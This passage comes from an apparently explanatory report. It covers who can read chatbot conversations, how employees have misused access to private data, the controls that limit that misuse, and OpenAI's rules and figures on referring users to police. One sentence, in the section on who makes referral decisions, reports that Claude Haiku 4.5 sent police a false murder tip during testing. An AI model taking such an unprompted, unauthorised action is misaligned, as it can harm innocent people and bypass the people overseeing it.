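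The judgment does not settle whether OpenAI's help page is informative enough. A regulator might accept "trusted service providers" as a description of the recipients, or decide that ordinary users would not take it to mean hundreds of people rating their chats. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which leads EU supervision of a number of global technology companies, has recently been in contact with several of them about AI agents and AI model training, according to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026). Rating replies is part of training, so those talks could extend to human readers.

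### Contractors at Anthropic, Google and Meta

OpenAI has people read chats to improve its models, and Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it does too. Constantin reports that Anthropic limits this review to users who have switched on the relevant setting and removes account identifiers first. OpenAI includes personal accounts unless the user opts out.

Google tells Gemini users outright that humans review some saved chats. OpenAI was less clear with its users. Its main description of human access lists "authorized personnel" and "trusted service providers", which many readers could take to mean a few engineers and a cloud storage company. Both companies warn users against entering confidential material.

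Meta's contractors have also seen private information that Facebook users shared with its chatbots, Fortune (2025) reported. Meta replied that it has strict policies on access to personal data and limits what personal information contractors see, but that those working on AI personalisation projects may see certain personal information as part of their work. OpenAI, by contrast, describes personal details in contractors' material as something its filter failed to catch. Meta forbids contractors on any project to share or misuse the information.

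### Pay and exposure to disturbing material

Project Lily reportedly pays more than $50 an hour. One reviewer called the job "very rote" and complained that the instructions kept changing and often contradicted one another, according to Tech Times UK. This is one worker's view, and conditions may differ between contracting firms and projects.

The work can still be upsetting. People use ChatGPT as a therapist or a friend and routinely ask it to keep what they tell it secret. A contractor assigned to count emojis may have to read about a stranger's divorce or abuse.

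Safety reviewers probably see more disturbing material, because classifiers pick out conversations that suggest violence or self-harm, and someone has to check suspected images of child sexual abuse. Like moderators at social media companies, they may spend whole shifts on such material. In its April 2026 account, OpenAI describes their training and duty of confidentiality but does not mention their hours, pay or any psychological support.

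Confidentiality rules protect users from gossip but can discourage reviewers from speaking publicly about bad conditions. Cox asked prompt reviewers at OpenAI and Anthropic to contact him through an encrypted app, on a device their employer did not own.

### Which limits can anyone check?

OpenAI says that a "limited number" of its personnel may access users' content. It gives no figure, so nobody outside the company could disprove this. SpaceXSI uses the same phrase about business data. The table sets out other limits that are specific enough for an auditor with access to company records to test.

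| Stated limit | What would show that the company had broken it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: a "limited number" of its personnel have access | Nothing, because there is no number |
| OpenAI: access on a "need-to-know basis" | Little, because OpenAI decides who needs to know |
| OpenAI: outside firms get the "minimum amount of content" needed | Material they did not need, though people could disagree about what that is |
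| OpenAI: no access for model improvement after a user opts out | An opted-out user's chat in a contractor's queue, unless the user had given feedback on it |
| OpenAI: it logs all access | A chat that someone opened without leaving an entry |
| OpenAI: personnel complete training first | A first access dated before the training |
| Anthropic: only designated trust and safety staff open chats for safety review | A safety review by anyone else |
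| Meta: it "intentionally" limits the personal information contractors see | Little, because Meta sets the limit and allows exceptions |

The promise to send outside firms the minimum content is the hardest to judge. A contractor checking for flattery may need the whole conversation, since a reply that looks generous on its own may be the tenth compliment in a row. It is less clear why a contractor checking for emojis needs to know where the user may live. OpenAI could give contractors the memory summary only when a reply draws on it, but its public description of the limit is not that detailed.

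Project Lily also showed that OpenAI's list of permitted reasons does little to limit how many chats people read to improve the model. The list allows that purpose, and almost any ordinary conversation could help with it. The opt-out is a firmer limit, but it protects only users who know about it.

An auditor could test the opt-out by opting out some test accounts and searching the contractors' queues for chats from those accounts. The auditor could test the logs by asking an employee to open a test conversation, then checking that an entry appeared. Users can't run either check. OpenAI says it logs access to their content but does not offer to show them the entries.

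## How have employees misused access to private data, and what prevents it?

Employees of technology companies have used their access to private data to taunt teenagers, watch women in their bedrooms, look up a foreign government's critics and search for reporters' sources. The cases below come from email, social media, taxi and home-camera companies. In most of them, employees used a tool provided for their work to look up people they had no legitimate reason to look up, and staff at an AI company could do the same.

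### Curiosity and stalking

David Barksdale helped keep Google's services running as a site reliability engineer, a job that gave him access to users' accounts. According to eCampus News' *Google engineer fired for accessing teens’ Gmail, chat logs* (2010), he opened the Gmail and Google Voice accounts of several teenagers he had met through a local technology group, then taunted them with what he found. Their parents complained, and Google quietly dismissed him in July 2010. The website Gawker made the case public about two months later.

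Google then confirmed that it had previously fired another employee for a similar breach, The Independent's *Google engineer fired for snooping on emails* reported. The company also promised to spend much more time auditing its logs. So it already had records of who opened what, but presumably nobody was checking them closely enough to notice Barksdale before the parents did.

Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, had far looser rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, alleged in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023) that until September 2017, every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could open any customer's videos, whether or not their work required it. According to the complaint, one employee watched thousands of recordings from the cameras of at least 81 women over three months that summer. He looked for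 cameras with names like "Master Bedroom" and often watched for an hour or more a day.

A colleague at Ring noticed how many accounts a male employee was viewing and told her supervisor, who replied that this was "normal" for an engineer. The supervisor did not escalate the report until noticing that the man was watching only "pretty girls". Ring then checked part of his activity and fired him.

Ring restricted employees' access in stages, but the abuse continued. In January 2018, an employee used a female colleague's email address to find her camera and watched her stored videos. That May, another employee gave a customer's ex-husband information about the customer's recordings. Ring did not require customers' consent for most staff access until February 2019. The FTC alleged that Ring "has no idea" how often employees abused their access because it had hardly monitored access before then.

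Curiosity is probably the most common motive and the hardest to document. Barksdale boasted to his victims, and a colleague noticed how much the Ring employee was watching, but someone who looks up an ex-girlfriend once and tells nobody gives no one a reason to complain.

### Bribery by a foreign state

Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East from 2013 to 2015. He handled requests for verified accounts and complaints about impostors, so Twitter gave him a tool called Profile Viewer, which showed a user's email address, phone number and IP address. Court rulings in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026) describe how he used it.

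In December 2014, Abouammo met Bader Binasaker, a close aide to the Saudi prince Mohammed bin Salman, in London. Binasaker gave him a watch worth about $42,000, although Twitter banned gifts worth more than $100. They discussed @mujtahidd, an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption. About a week later, Abouammo opened that account in Profile Viewer, and he did so on six more days over the next ten weeks. Binasaker wired him $100,000 in February 2015 and made two more payments of the same size after Abouammo left Twitter that May.

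Investigators never recovered the WhatsApp messages between the two men, so they had no direct evidence that Abouammo had passed anything on. But Twitter's logs showed when he had looked up the account, and prosecutors could compare those dates with the meetings and payments. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, among other crimes, and the judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2024 but ordered a new sentencing. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned only his conviction for falsifying a document, because prosecutors had tried him on that charge in the wrong state (Raymond, 2026, *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*).

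Abouammo also introduced Binasaker to Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter engineer who could see more user data than Abouammo could. Alzabarah accessed the @mujtahidd account a week after meeting Binasaker in May 2015 and kept doing so until at least September. Twitter questioned him that December. He left for Saudi Arabia the next day and resigned by email on the way, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*. He has never stood trial.

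At Abouammo's sentencing, a woman testified that the authorities in Saudi Arabia had detained her brother, a Red Cross worker there, for running a satirical Twitter account, and had tortured him. He has since disappeared. Whether or not a Twitter employee helped identify him, her testimony shows why a user's email address or phone number could be worth $100,000 to a government.

Another Saudi dissident, Omar Abdulaziz, sued Twitter for failing to keep Saudi agents out of his account. In 2024 an appeals court ruled that he had sued too late, according to Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Hack Suit by Saudi Dissident Gets Thrown Out on Appeal* (2024). The judges held that he had "reason to discover" his claim by 2016, and California law gave him two years from then to sue.

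### Watching reporters and hunting for leaks

Uber staff could use an internal tool called "God View" to see all the passengers and drivers in an area on a map. Fortune (2016) reported that the company's New York manager looked up reporters' use of the service without their permission, partly through this tool. In November 2014, the press reported that an Uber executive had suggested looking into the "personal lives" of journalists who criticised the company.

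Uber responded by publicly promising that specialists were closely monitoring access to riders' accounts "on an ongoing basis". The FTC's *Complaint* against Uber alleges that it did not keep this promise. Uber built an automated monitoring system that December but did not design or staff it to cope with thousands of employees. It abandoned the system in August 2015 and was slow to follow up on alerts from the replacement until May 2016. For about six months of that period, Uber monitored access only to the accounts of high-profile insiders, such as its executives. For other accounts, it relied on employees to report one another.

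Internal audit employees at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, misused private data while trying to find out who was leaking company information to reporters. According to Fortune (2022), they opened data from some journalists' TikTok accounts, including IP addresses, to see whether the journalists had been in contact with employees. An IP address gives a rough location, so a match with an employee's could suggest that the two had met.

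An outside law firm discovered this after *Forbes* reported that ByteDance staff planned to track some US users' locations through the app. ByteDance fired three people, and a fourth resigned. According to Rappler, the company fired its chief internal auditor, and the executive who resigned was his boss, who reported directly to ByteDance's chief executive.

### Has anyone misused chatbot conversations?

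No confirmed case of an AI company's employee misusing users' conversations appears to be public as of December 2026. Several known cases at OpenAI involve the company's own secrets. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports that the three left over their handling of confidential company information. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, citing *Wired*, reports that the company also fired an employee for using its secrets to bet on prediction markets.

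This is only weak evidence that chats are safe from staff. Google did not announce Barksdale's dismissal, and the incidents in the Ring complaint came to light because employees and a whistleblower reported them. An AI company could have fired someone for reading an ex-partner's chats without the public hearing about it. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some staff were raising concerns about OpenAI's security practices before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, but this does not show that anyone had opened users' chats improperly.

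### Why chat histories are a valuable target

Abouammo could find out how to reach a dissident, and a Ring employee could see what happened in front of a camera. A chat history may also contain what a person fears and plans to do next, in their own words. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports that, according to the FBI, the engineer used the chatbot to work out how to plant a secret recorder at the office. If so, the chat recorded a plan that he is unlikely to have posted on social media.

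*The Secrets OpenAI Revealed About ChatGPT*, by Palazzolo and Holmes, reports an OpenAI study in which non-work queries rose from 53% to 73% of all ChatGPT queries in a year. Most of these were the kind of requests for information people used to type into Google. Many are dull on their own, but a blackmailer would learn a great deal from a month of questions about a lump, a divorce lawyer and a second bank account.

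Text is also quicker to exploit than video. The Ring employee had to watch his victims' videos for hours. Someone with unrestricted access to stored chats could search them for a name in seconds and have a language model summarise everything a user had written in two years. With access to the short notes that OpenAI writes about earlier signs of danger, they would not even need to do that.

The Los Angeles Times (2022) reported that after Abouammo's sentencing, a US attorney warned that "foreign governments will bribe insiders" for user data held by social media companies. Governments that paid for email addresses would presumably pay more for dissidents' chats.

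### Limiting what staff can open

The simplest control is access by role, where a person's job determines which data they can open. If Ring had used it from the start, an engineer working on outdoor floodlight cameras could not have watched videos from bedrooms. Access by role would not have stopped Abouammo, because he checked accounts as part of his job.

A company can make access temporary and tie it to a case number for employees like Abouammo. An employee who receives a complaint about an impostor can then open the accounts involved for, say, an hour before the permission expires. Abouammo would have needed a new case for each of the seven days he opened the @mujtahidd account. He might have invented some, but each would have left a false complaint that someone could find.

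A company can also require a second person to approve access, but this works only if the approver is independent and asks questions. Abouammo and Alzabarah knew each other, and either might have approved the other's request. Abouammo also looked up an account that Twitter had suspended for impersonating a Saudi official, and a busy colleague could easily have assumed the lookup was part of his job. An approver on another team, with no stake in Twitter's growth in Saudi Arabia, would have been harder to persuade.

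Hiding users' identities prevents two kinds of search. Barksdale wanted the messages of teenagers he knew, so a tool that did not accept names or email addresses would have stopped him. Abouammo wanted to know who was behind an account, so to stop him Twitter would have had to hide the account's email address and phone number until someone approved their release.

Determined insiders may go around the tool. In February 2018, the month Ring began requiring engineers to have a business need for access, a contractor in Ukraine built an unauthorised route into its systems to try to reach customers' videos. Ring's software did not detect it, and the company found out only because an employee happened to report it.

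### Detecting misuse

A log should show who opened which record, when, and why. Until about September 2014, all programs and engineers at Uber could use a single key to a store of sensitive data, so a log of that key's use could not have shown which engineer had opened a file.

Insiders with enough access may also try to alter or delete the logs of their activity. One defence is to include in each log entry a hash of the previous entry. If someone alters or deletes an entry, the later hashes no longer match. An administrator could recalculate all the hashes, so the company should also send copies of the logs to a system that the administrator cannot change. According to the record before the U.S. Supreme Court, Peiter Zatko, Twitter's head of security from 2020 to 2022, alleged that the company had no logs of what engineers did in its live systems. The logs that helped convict Abouammo came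 from Profile Viewer.

A person or software has to check the logs. If an auditor reviewed a random 1% of all accesses and the Ring employee opened 1,000 recordings, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Abouammo opened the dissident's account on seven days. If each day counts as one access, the chance of missing all seven would be 0.99⁷, or about 93%. Random audits are therefore poor at catching spies, who may need only one record, though they work well against employees who browse widely.

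An auditor can also see an improper access and mistake it for ordinary work, as the Ring supervisor did. Case numbers help with both problems, because software can compare every access with the list of open cases and report any that don't match. OpenAI's logs would support this comparison only if staff also had to record a reason for each access.

Decoy records are fake accounts that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. Ring could have created a fake camera called "Master Bedroom" and investigated anyone who watched it. A decoy would probably not have caught Abouammo, who knew which account he wanted. An alert on the real account, similar to the monitoring Uber reserved for its executives' accounts, might have caught him. A company could put similar alerts on the accounts of dissidents and reporters, but it would then have to protect the list of those accounts from the same insiders.

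Dismissal deters people who want to keep their jobs, but someone about to resign may not fear it. It did little harm to Alzabarah, who fled and then found work at Mohammed bin Salman's foundation. A whistleblower alleged that a Ring employee took copies of videos when he left in 2019. Companies should therefore end employees' access by the time they leave and check what they opened in the preceding weeks.

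### One flagged chat with every control in place

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he knows which train his former boss takes on Thursdays and that he has bought a knife. A classifier flags the chat. The system opens a case, replaces the account name with a code and masks the names in the text. It then assigns the case to a trained safety reviewer, who can view this conversation for one hour. An engineer who enters the same case number gets an error message.

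The reviewer thinks the threat may be real and wants to read the user's chats from the past month. She writes down why, and a colleague on another team approves. The older chats show that the user has been following his boss, so she passes the case to an investigator, who needs the user's name to call the police. A privacy lawyer agrees, and the system reveals the name to the investigator but not to the reviewer. Each step adds an entry to a log that none of them can edit. Overnight, software checks that every entry matches the case, and an auditor later rereads a sample of closed cases to see whether the reasons were good.

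Suppose the reviewer recognises the user as her neighbour and is curious about his marriage. She can't search for him by name, and her permission doesn't cover his other chats. She could claim that she needs them for the case, but a colleague would have to approve the request, and it would stay on record under her name. If she browses other accounts, she may open a decoy account. None of these controls stops her from remembering what she has already read or photographing the screen.

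These checks take time, and the user may be on his way to the station. Hospitals often handle a similar problem with "break-glass" access to patients' records, which lets staff open a record at once and justify it afterwards. An AI company could do the same for urgent threats. It should then check every emergency access, because this would be the easiest way for a dishonest employee to read private conversations.

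### When managers want the data

These controls may not stop executives, who can order someone to open the data. The people who approve requests, read the logs and decide on dismissals may all work for them. Auditors are also normally trusted to catch this kind of abuse, but at ByteDance they committed it.

If a newspaper published an AI company's internal memo, an executive could ask staff to search all stored chats for sentences from it, in case the leaker had pasted the memo into a personal account. Staff could also open the reporter's chats, and might find her source if she had used the chatbot to tidy her interview notes. A critic's chats about depression could help someone discredit him, and a rival's employees may have asked the chatbot to improve a pricing plan.

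No public evidence shows that an AI company has done any of this, but OpenAI reportedly uses a similar method on its own staff. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI's security team gives a news article to a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The software then suggests files or channels that contain the leaked information and shows who had access to them. Nothing in the report suggests that it searches users' chats, but the same method would work on them. OpenAI permits access to chats to investigate "a security incident", which an executive might interpret broadly enough to include a leak.

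A second approver helps against this kind of misuse only if the executive cannot fire that person. A company could require an outside lawyer to approve any search aimed at a reporter, a critic or a competitor, and send copies of its access logs to an auditor who reports to the board. Deleting chats sooner would also help by leaving fewer for an executive to search.

### What certificates and regulators' orders verify

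Companies that sell software to businesses often commission a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines their security controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Companies can also be certified under ISO 27001, an international standard that requires a system for managing security risks.

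An auditor preparing a Type 2 report might take 25 requests for access and confirm that a manager approved each one. Similar tests could have exposed the absence of limits at Ring. But the auditor does not normally judge whether the manager was right to approve a request, so a search of private data to find a leaker could pass if a manager had approved it. The company also chooses which products the report covers and whether it includes privacy as well as security, so a report on a business product may not cover the consumer app.

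Regulators can impose duties that companies would not choose themselves. The FTC's final order forbids Uber to misrepresent how it monitors employees' access to personal data. It also requires Uber to submit an outside assessment of its privacy programme to the FTC every two years for 20 years. In the Ring case, the FTC's proposed order called for the company to pay $5.8 million and delete algorithms built from videos it had unlawfully reviewed, according to EPIC's *FTC Finds Amazon Ring Cameras Responsible for “Egregious Violations of Users’ Privacy”* (2023).

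The FTC's charge about monitoring at Uber depended on the company's public promise to monitor access closely and continuously. OpenAI's promise that a "limited number" of staff have access is vaguer, so it is harder for a regulator to disprove. OpenAI could still face a charge, because the FTC also accused Ring of unfair practices, which does not require a broken promise.

An assessment every two years can show that a company has a monitoring system and perhaps that the system works, but it won't catch an employee who looks up a single dissident between assessments. Twitter had been under an FTC order to protect users' non-public information since 2011, more than three years before Abouammo first accessed the @mujtahidd account. In 2022, Zatko alleged that Twitter was still not complying, and that about half of its 10,000 employees had access to live systems and user data.

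## When do AI companies report a user to the police on their own initiative?

Under a rule published in April 2026, OpenAI notifies the police when a user's conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others." The version it described in August 2025 was narrower and allowed the company not to report a case even if it qualified.

### How OpenAI lowered its threshold

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a small team that reads the conversations of users who seem to be planning to hurt someone. If the team finds "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI "may refer it to law enforcement". The company published this in August 2025, two months after it banned the future Tumbler Ridge shooter without telling the police.

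OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained that decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, sixteen days after the shooting (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that in June 2025 OpenAI had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" that it then required for a referral. OpenAI had since made its criteria "more flexible", she wrote, because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and it would report the same account under the new criteria.

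The letter followed a meeting that had disappointed Canadian ministers, one of whom threatened legislation, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. O'Leary said OpenAI had worked on the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so the company had probably begun to loosen them before the attack. She did not offer to reopen cases that staff had closed under the old criteria, but Solomon soon asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, according to Osman's (2026) *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

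In April, OpenAI set out the flexible criteria in a post for the general public and replaced "may refer" with "we notify".

A hypothetical chat shows why the wording matters. Over three weeks, a man who lost his warehouse job tells ChatGPT that everyone there humiliated him. He asks how long the police usually take to reach the industrial estate and whether people remember the names of past attackers. One Sunday night, he writes that he has found someone to take his dog. He never mentions a specific person, weapon or day.

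| Date | What reviewers had to find | Likely result for the warehouse chat |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | "Credible and imminent planning" | No referral, because he describes no plan |
| August 2025 | "An imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | Doubtful, and OpenAI could still decline |
| February and April 2026 | An "imminent and credible risk", even if he leaves out target, means and timing | A referral, if reviewers connect the dog with the other messages |

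A reviewer can point to planning or threats in the text, but a risk is the reviewer's own estimate of what the user will do. A combination of hints can therefore meet the 2026 criteria, and the result depends much more on which reviewer reads the conversation.

OpenAI kept the word "imminent", which fits awkwardly with a rule that doesn't require the user to mention a date. In the warehouse chat, only the message about the dog suggests that something will happen soon. Without it, the man looks like many other people who hate a former employer, and a careful reviewer might close the case even under the 2026 wording. If he had named a weapon and Thursday's night shift, every version of the wording would have allowed a referral.

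Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says current models cannot "reliably" tell whether a conversation is hypothetical or likely to lead to harm (*The chatbot murder guide*, an Al Jazeera article republished by Dominican Republic Post, 2026).

The April rule also refers to "harm", where the August one required "serious physical harm". Taken literally, the new wording could cover a user who is stalking someone online but has no plan to attack them, though OpenAI may only have been shortening the phrase.

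### Who makes the decision

According to O'Leary, reviewers, investigators and mental health experts assess cases at OpenAI, and law enforcement experts helped it refine the criteria. OpenAI does not disclose who makes the final decision. Its August 2025 post said "human reviewers" would determine whether there was an imminent threat, while the April post says only that "we" notify the police. Neither post mentions lawyers or executives, although lawyers would normally care whether the company may hand over the data, and executives would care how the decision will look if it becomes public.

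The April post also sets no time limit for reviewing a possible attack. A referral may then pass through several offices before reaching anyone near the user. In one Brazilian case, OpenAI gave information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. O'Leary promised Canada direct points of contact with its police so that information would arrive faster.

Staff make these reports, not the model. In *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police during testing*, Stan (2026) reports that Anthropic classed it as an unintended action when Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder case during testing.

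### A threat against Anthropic's chief executive

Anthropic also reported a Claude user to San Francisco police in August 2026, over conversations that allegedly threatened its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The user had claimed to own an AR-15 rifle and suggested that he had Amodei "in his sights", according to a police report cited by the *San Francisco Standard* and relayed by Dominican Republic Post. He told the *Standard* that he had been joking. Police did not detain or charge him.

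This user specified a target and a weapon, which the man in the warehouse example did not. If he was joking, explicit details are a poor guide to intent, because someone planning a murder has more reason to leave them out than someone who is joking. That supports OpenAI's decision to stop expecting a complete plan. It also means a company cannot avoid reporting people who are joking by reporting only the most explicit threats.

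A company may be more willing to call the police when the person threatened is its own chief executive. It knows his movements, employs people to protect him and has an interest in his safety. One case isn't enough to tell whether Anthropic would also have reported a user who threatened his ex-wife.

In December 2026, 21 US prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, X and other companies, asking them to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms and refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). They also asked each company to publish its firearm safety policies in one place.

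The prosecutors complain that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police about users who indicate a plan to harm others. They are right that nothing in OpenAI's policy compels a referral. The policy includes the words "we notify", but OpenAI wrote them itself, keeps the criteria flexible and can change the policy whenever it likes.

Civil liberties lawyer Jenin Younes sees a danger in requiring companies to report users. A company that doesn't already scan chats for threats would have to start, and she told Al Jazeera that forcing companies to build such a system is "probably a bridge too far". Her objection is weaker for OpenAI, which already scans chats.

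### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI said in *Community safety report and new protections for teens* that it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals" between July and September. That is about 15 a week and, over the three months, roughly one referral for every six million of its 1.2 billion weekly users.

Police send OpenAI emergency requests much less often than OpenAI makes referrals to them. OpenAI received 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, fewer than five a month, while in the third quarter it made about 67 referrals a month. The figures cover different periods, but they suggest that OpenAI starts most of its urgent contact with the police over violence.

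Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more common than violence referrals. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the first half of the year to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for them. That was about 300 times the rate at which it made violence referrals in the third quarter. US law requires the child safety reports, and staff can often confirm what an image shows, whereas a violence referral depends on predicting what someone will do.

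Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the post does not name the countries or agencies that received the 200 referrals, or give the number that led to arrests or charges. The post also gives no figure for an earlier quarter.

Without an earlier figure, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the looser criteria changed the number of referrals. If the company made 20 referrals in the third quarter of 2025, the number has grown tenfold, but if it made 180, the new wording had little effect. The countries matter because a police visit is riskier where officers torture suspects than in Norway.

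OpenAI also omitted an error rate, so we can't tell from the published count how many of the 200 users were preparing an attack. If 150 were, the reviewers are remarkably good at their job. But it could also be that only ten were, and OpenAI reported 190 people to the police who posed no real danger. Some would still think that worthwhile to stop ten attacks.

OpenAI says the referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots." It links to two news reports, one about the Brazilian case and one about cyberstalking in Florida. OpenAI chose both examples, so they are weak evidence about its other referrals. The Florida case suggests that OpenAI also counts referrals as successes when they don't involve a planned killing.

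More detail may come in early 2027, when OpenAI plans to publish the first of its six-monthly Community Safety Reports. It will cover July to December 2026, which includes the quarter with the 200 referrals. The company promises anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo points out that it has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot check the current figure.

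### Bans, paused accounts and helplines

OpenAI handles most cases of violent content without contacting the police, usually by banning the user. A ban takes away a tool that might help with an attack, but it leaves the person free and angry, and the company can no longer see what they are planning. The person can also open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. OpenAI discovered that account only after the shooter's name became public. O'Leary promised better detection of people who return after a ban.

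OpenAI announced a milder step in October 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when the user seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming someone. If that happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. ChatGPT might end the warehouse worker's conversation long before anyone considered calling the police. That could interrupt his brooding or send him to another chatbot, whose staff would know nothing about the previous three weeks.

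When users talk about suicide, the model offers crisis resources. ChatGPT refers them to the 988 crisis line in the United States, Samaritans in Britain and an international directory elsewhere. This needs no human reviewer and discloses nothing to anyone, but it works only if the user contacts the service.

### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced alerts for parents of teenagers in acute distress. A small team reviews each case first. OpenAI did not specify who these reviewers were, according to The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT's new parental controls* (2025).

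OpenAI accepts more false alarms when alerting parents than when contacting the police. It acknowledged that it might sometimes alert parents when there was no real danger, but thought this better than staying silent. The difference is reasonable because a mistaken alert usually leads to an uncomfortable talk at home, while a mistaken police referral can bring armed officers. However, the alert may go to a violent parent who is the cause of the teenager's distress.

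Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents when it closes their teenager's account over violence, according to Constantin's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (2026). It is working on a similar notice for paused accounts. In August, it planned to add alerts about eating disorders within weeks, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

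According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically gives the stricter teen version to anyone who states an age from 13 to 17 or whose age its software estimates to be under 18. The alerts still depend on linked accounts, so a teenager can have the teen version with no adult set up to receive them.

Adults can choose someone to receive a similar alert, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they agree that it is serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message to tell them that self-harm came up and encourage them to check in, without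 including any of the chat.

The warning lets the user speak first, which may be kinder than a surprise call from a worried contact. It also gives a user who doesn't want interference time to act. Users can remove their contact at any time, but it is unclear from the announcement whether doing so after the warning would stop the alert.

Trusted Contact covers only self-harm. If the warehouse worker had nominated his brother, OpenAI would not use it to alert the brother to signs that the worker might attack his old workplace. A relative might know at once whether he was serious, and could perhaps calm him down without the police.

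### Why OpenAI treats self-harm differently

In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, "to respect people's privacy given the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions." The April 2026 rule still mentions only harm to others.

The best argument for this exception is that people confide in a chatbot partly because they expect no consequences. If they learned that mentioning suicide could bring the police, many would stop mentioning it, and ChatGPT could no longer steer them towards help. A visit from officers can also frighten or humiliate someone in crisis. A suicidal person threatens nobody else, so the company has weaker grounds for overriding their wishes.

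OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users expressed a risk of self-harm or suicide, according to *ChatGPT Adds ‘Trusted Contact’ Feature to Send Alerts When Conversations Get Dangerous*. If that share still held among 1.2 billion users, it would be 1.8 million people a week. Referring even one in a hundred of them to the police would mean 18,000 referrals a week, compared with about 15 for violence. Most of those 18,000 would probably concern people in no immediate danger.

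But sometimes nobody else knows that a user is suicidal. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died after confiding her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot and not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her mother knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, but attributed this to a job search. A helpline number helps only if the user asks for help, and a company can alert a trusted contact only if the user has already named one.

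Her case is a strong reason to make an exception for adults who describe a plan to die that night, but a much weaker reason to refer everyone who expresses despair. Where a mental health crisis team exists, it could visit instead of the police.

OpenAI has already accepted that it can override privacy for teenagers. In *Introducing parental controls*, the company said it was working out when to contact the police or other emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to a teenager's life and could not reach a parent. Its announcement of Trusted Contact doesn't describe contacting emergency services when an adult's trusted contact doesn't answer.

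The two kinds of harm can also be hard to tell apart. A man who intends to kill his family and then himself falls under the rule on harm to others, but reviewers will know this only if he mentions his family. If he writes only about his own death, ChatGPT will give him a helpline number.

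## What happens when a dangerous conversation is not reported or is read too late?

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Eight months earlier, OpenAI staff had read some of her ChatGPT conversations, banned her account and decided not to call the police. A company can also fail because it reads a conversation too late or because its alert system does not send alerts.

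### Tumbler Ridge, from the flag to the attack

Over several days in June 2025, Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's misuse-detection software flagged her account, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). About a dozen employees then discussed what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact Canadian police, but management decided against it.

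The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* retells this account of the debate from *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI confirmed that it considered a referral. It says it found no credible or imminent planning and banned the account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*.

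Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. On the day of the attack, she killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and a teaching assistant before shooting herself. Police said the students were 12 or 13 years old and that about 25 other people were injured.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting, a police spokesman confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*. The public learned of the June decision from the *Journal* about ten days after the attack. That spring, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

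### The lawsuits

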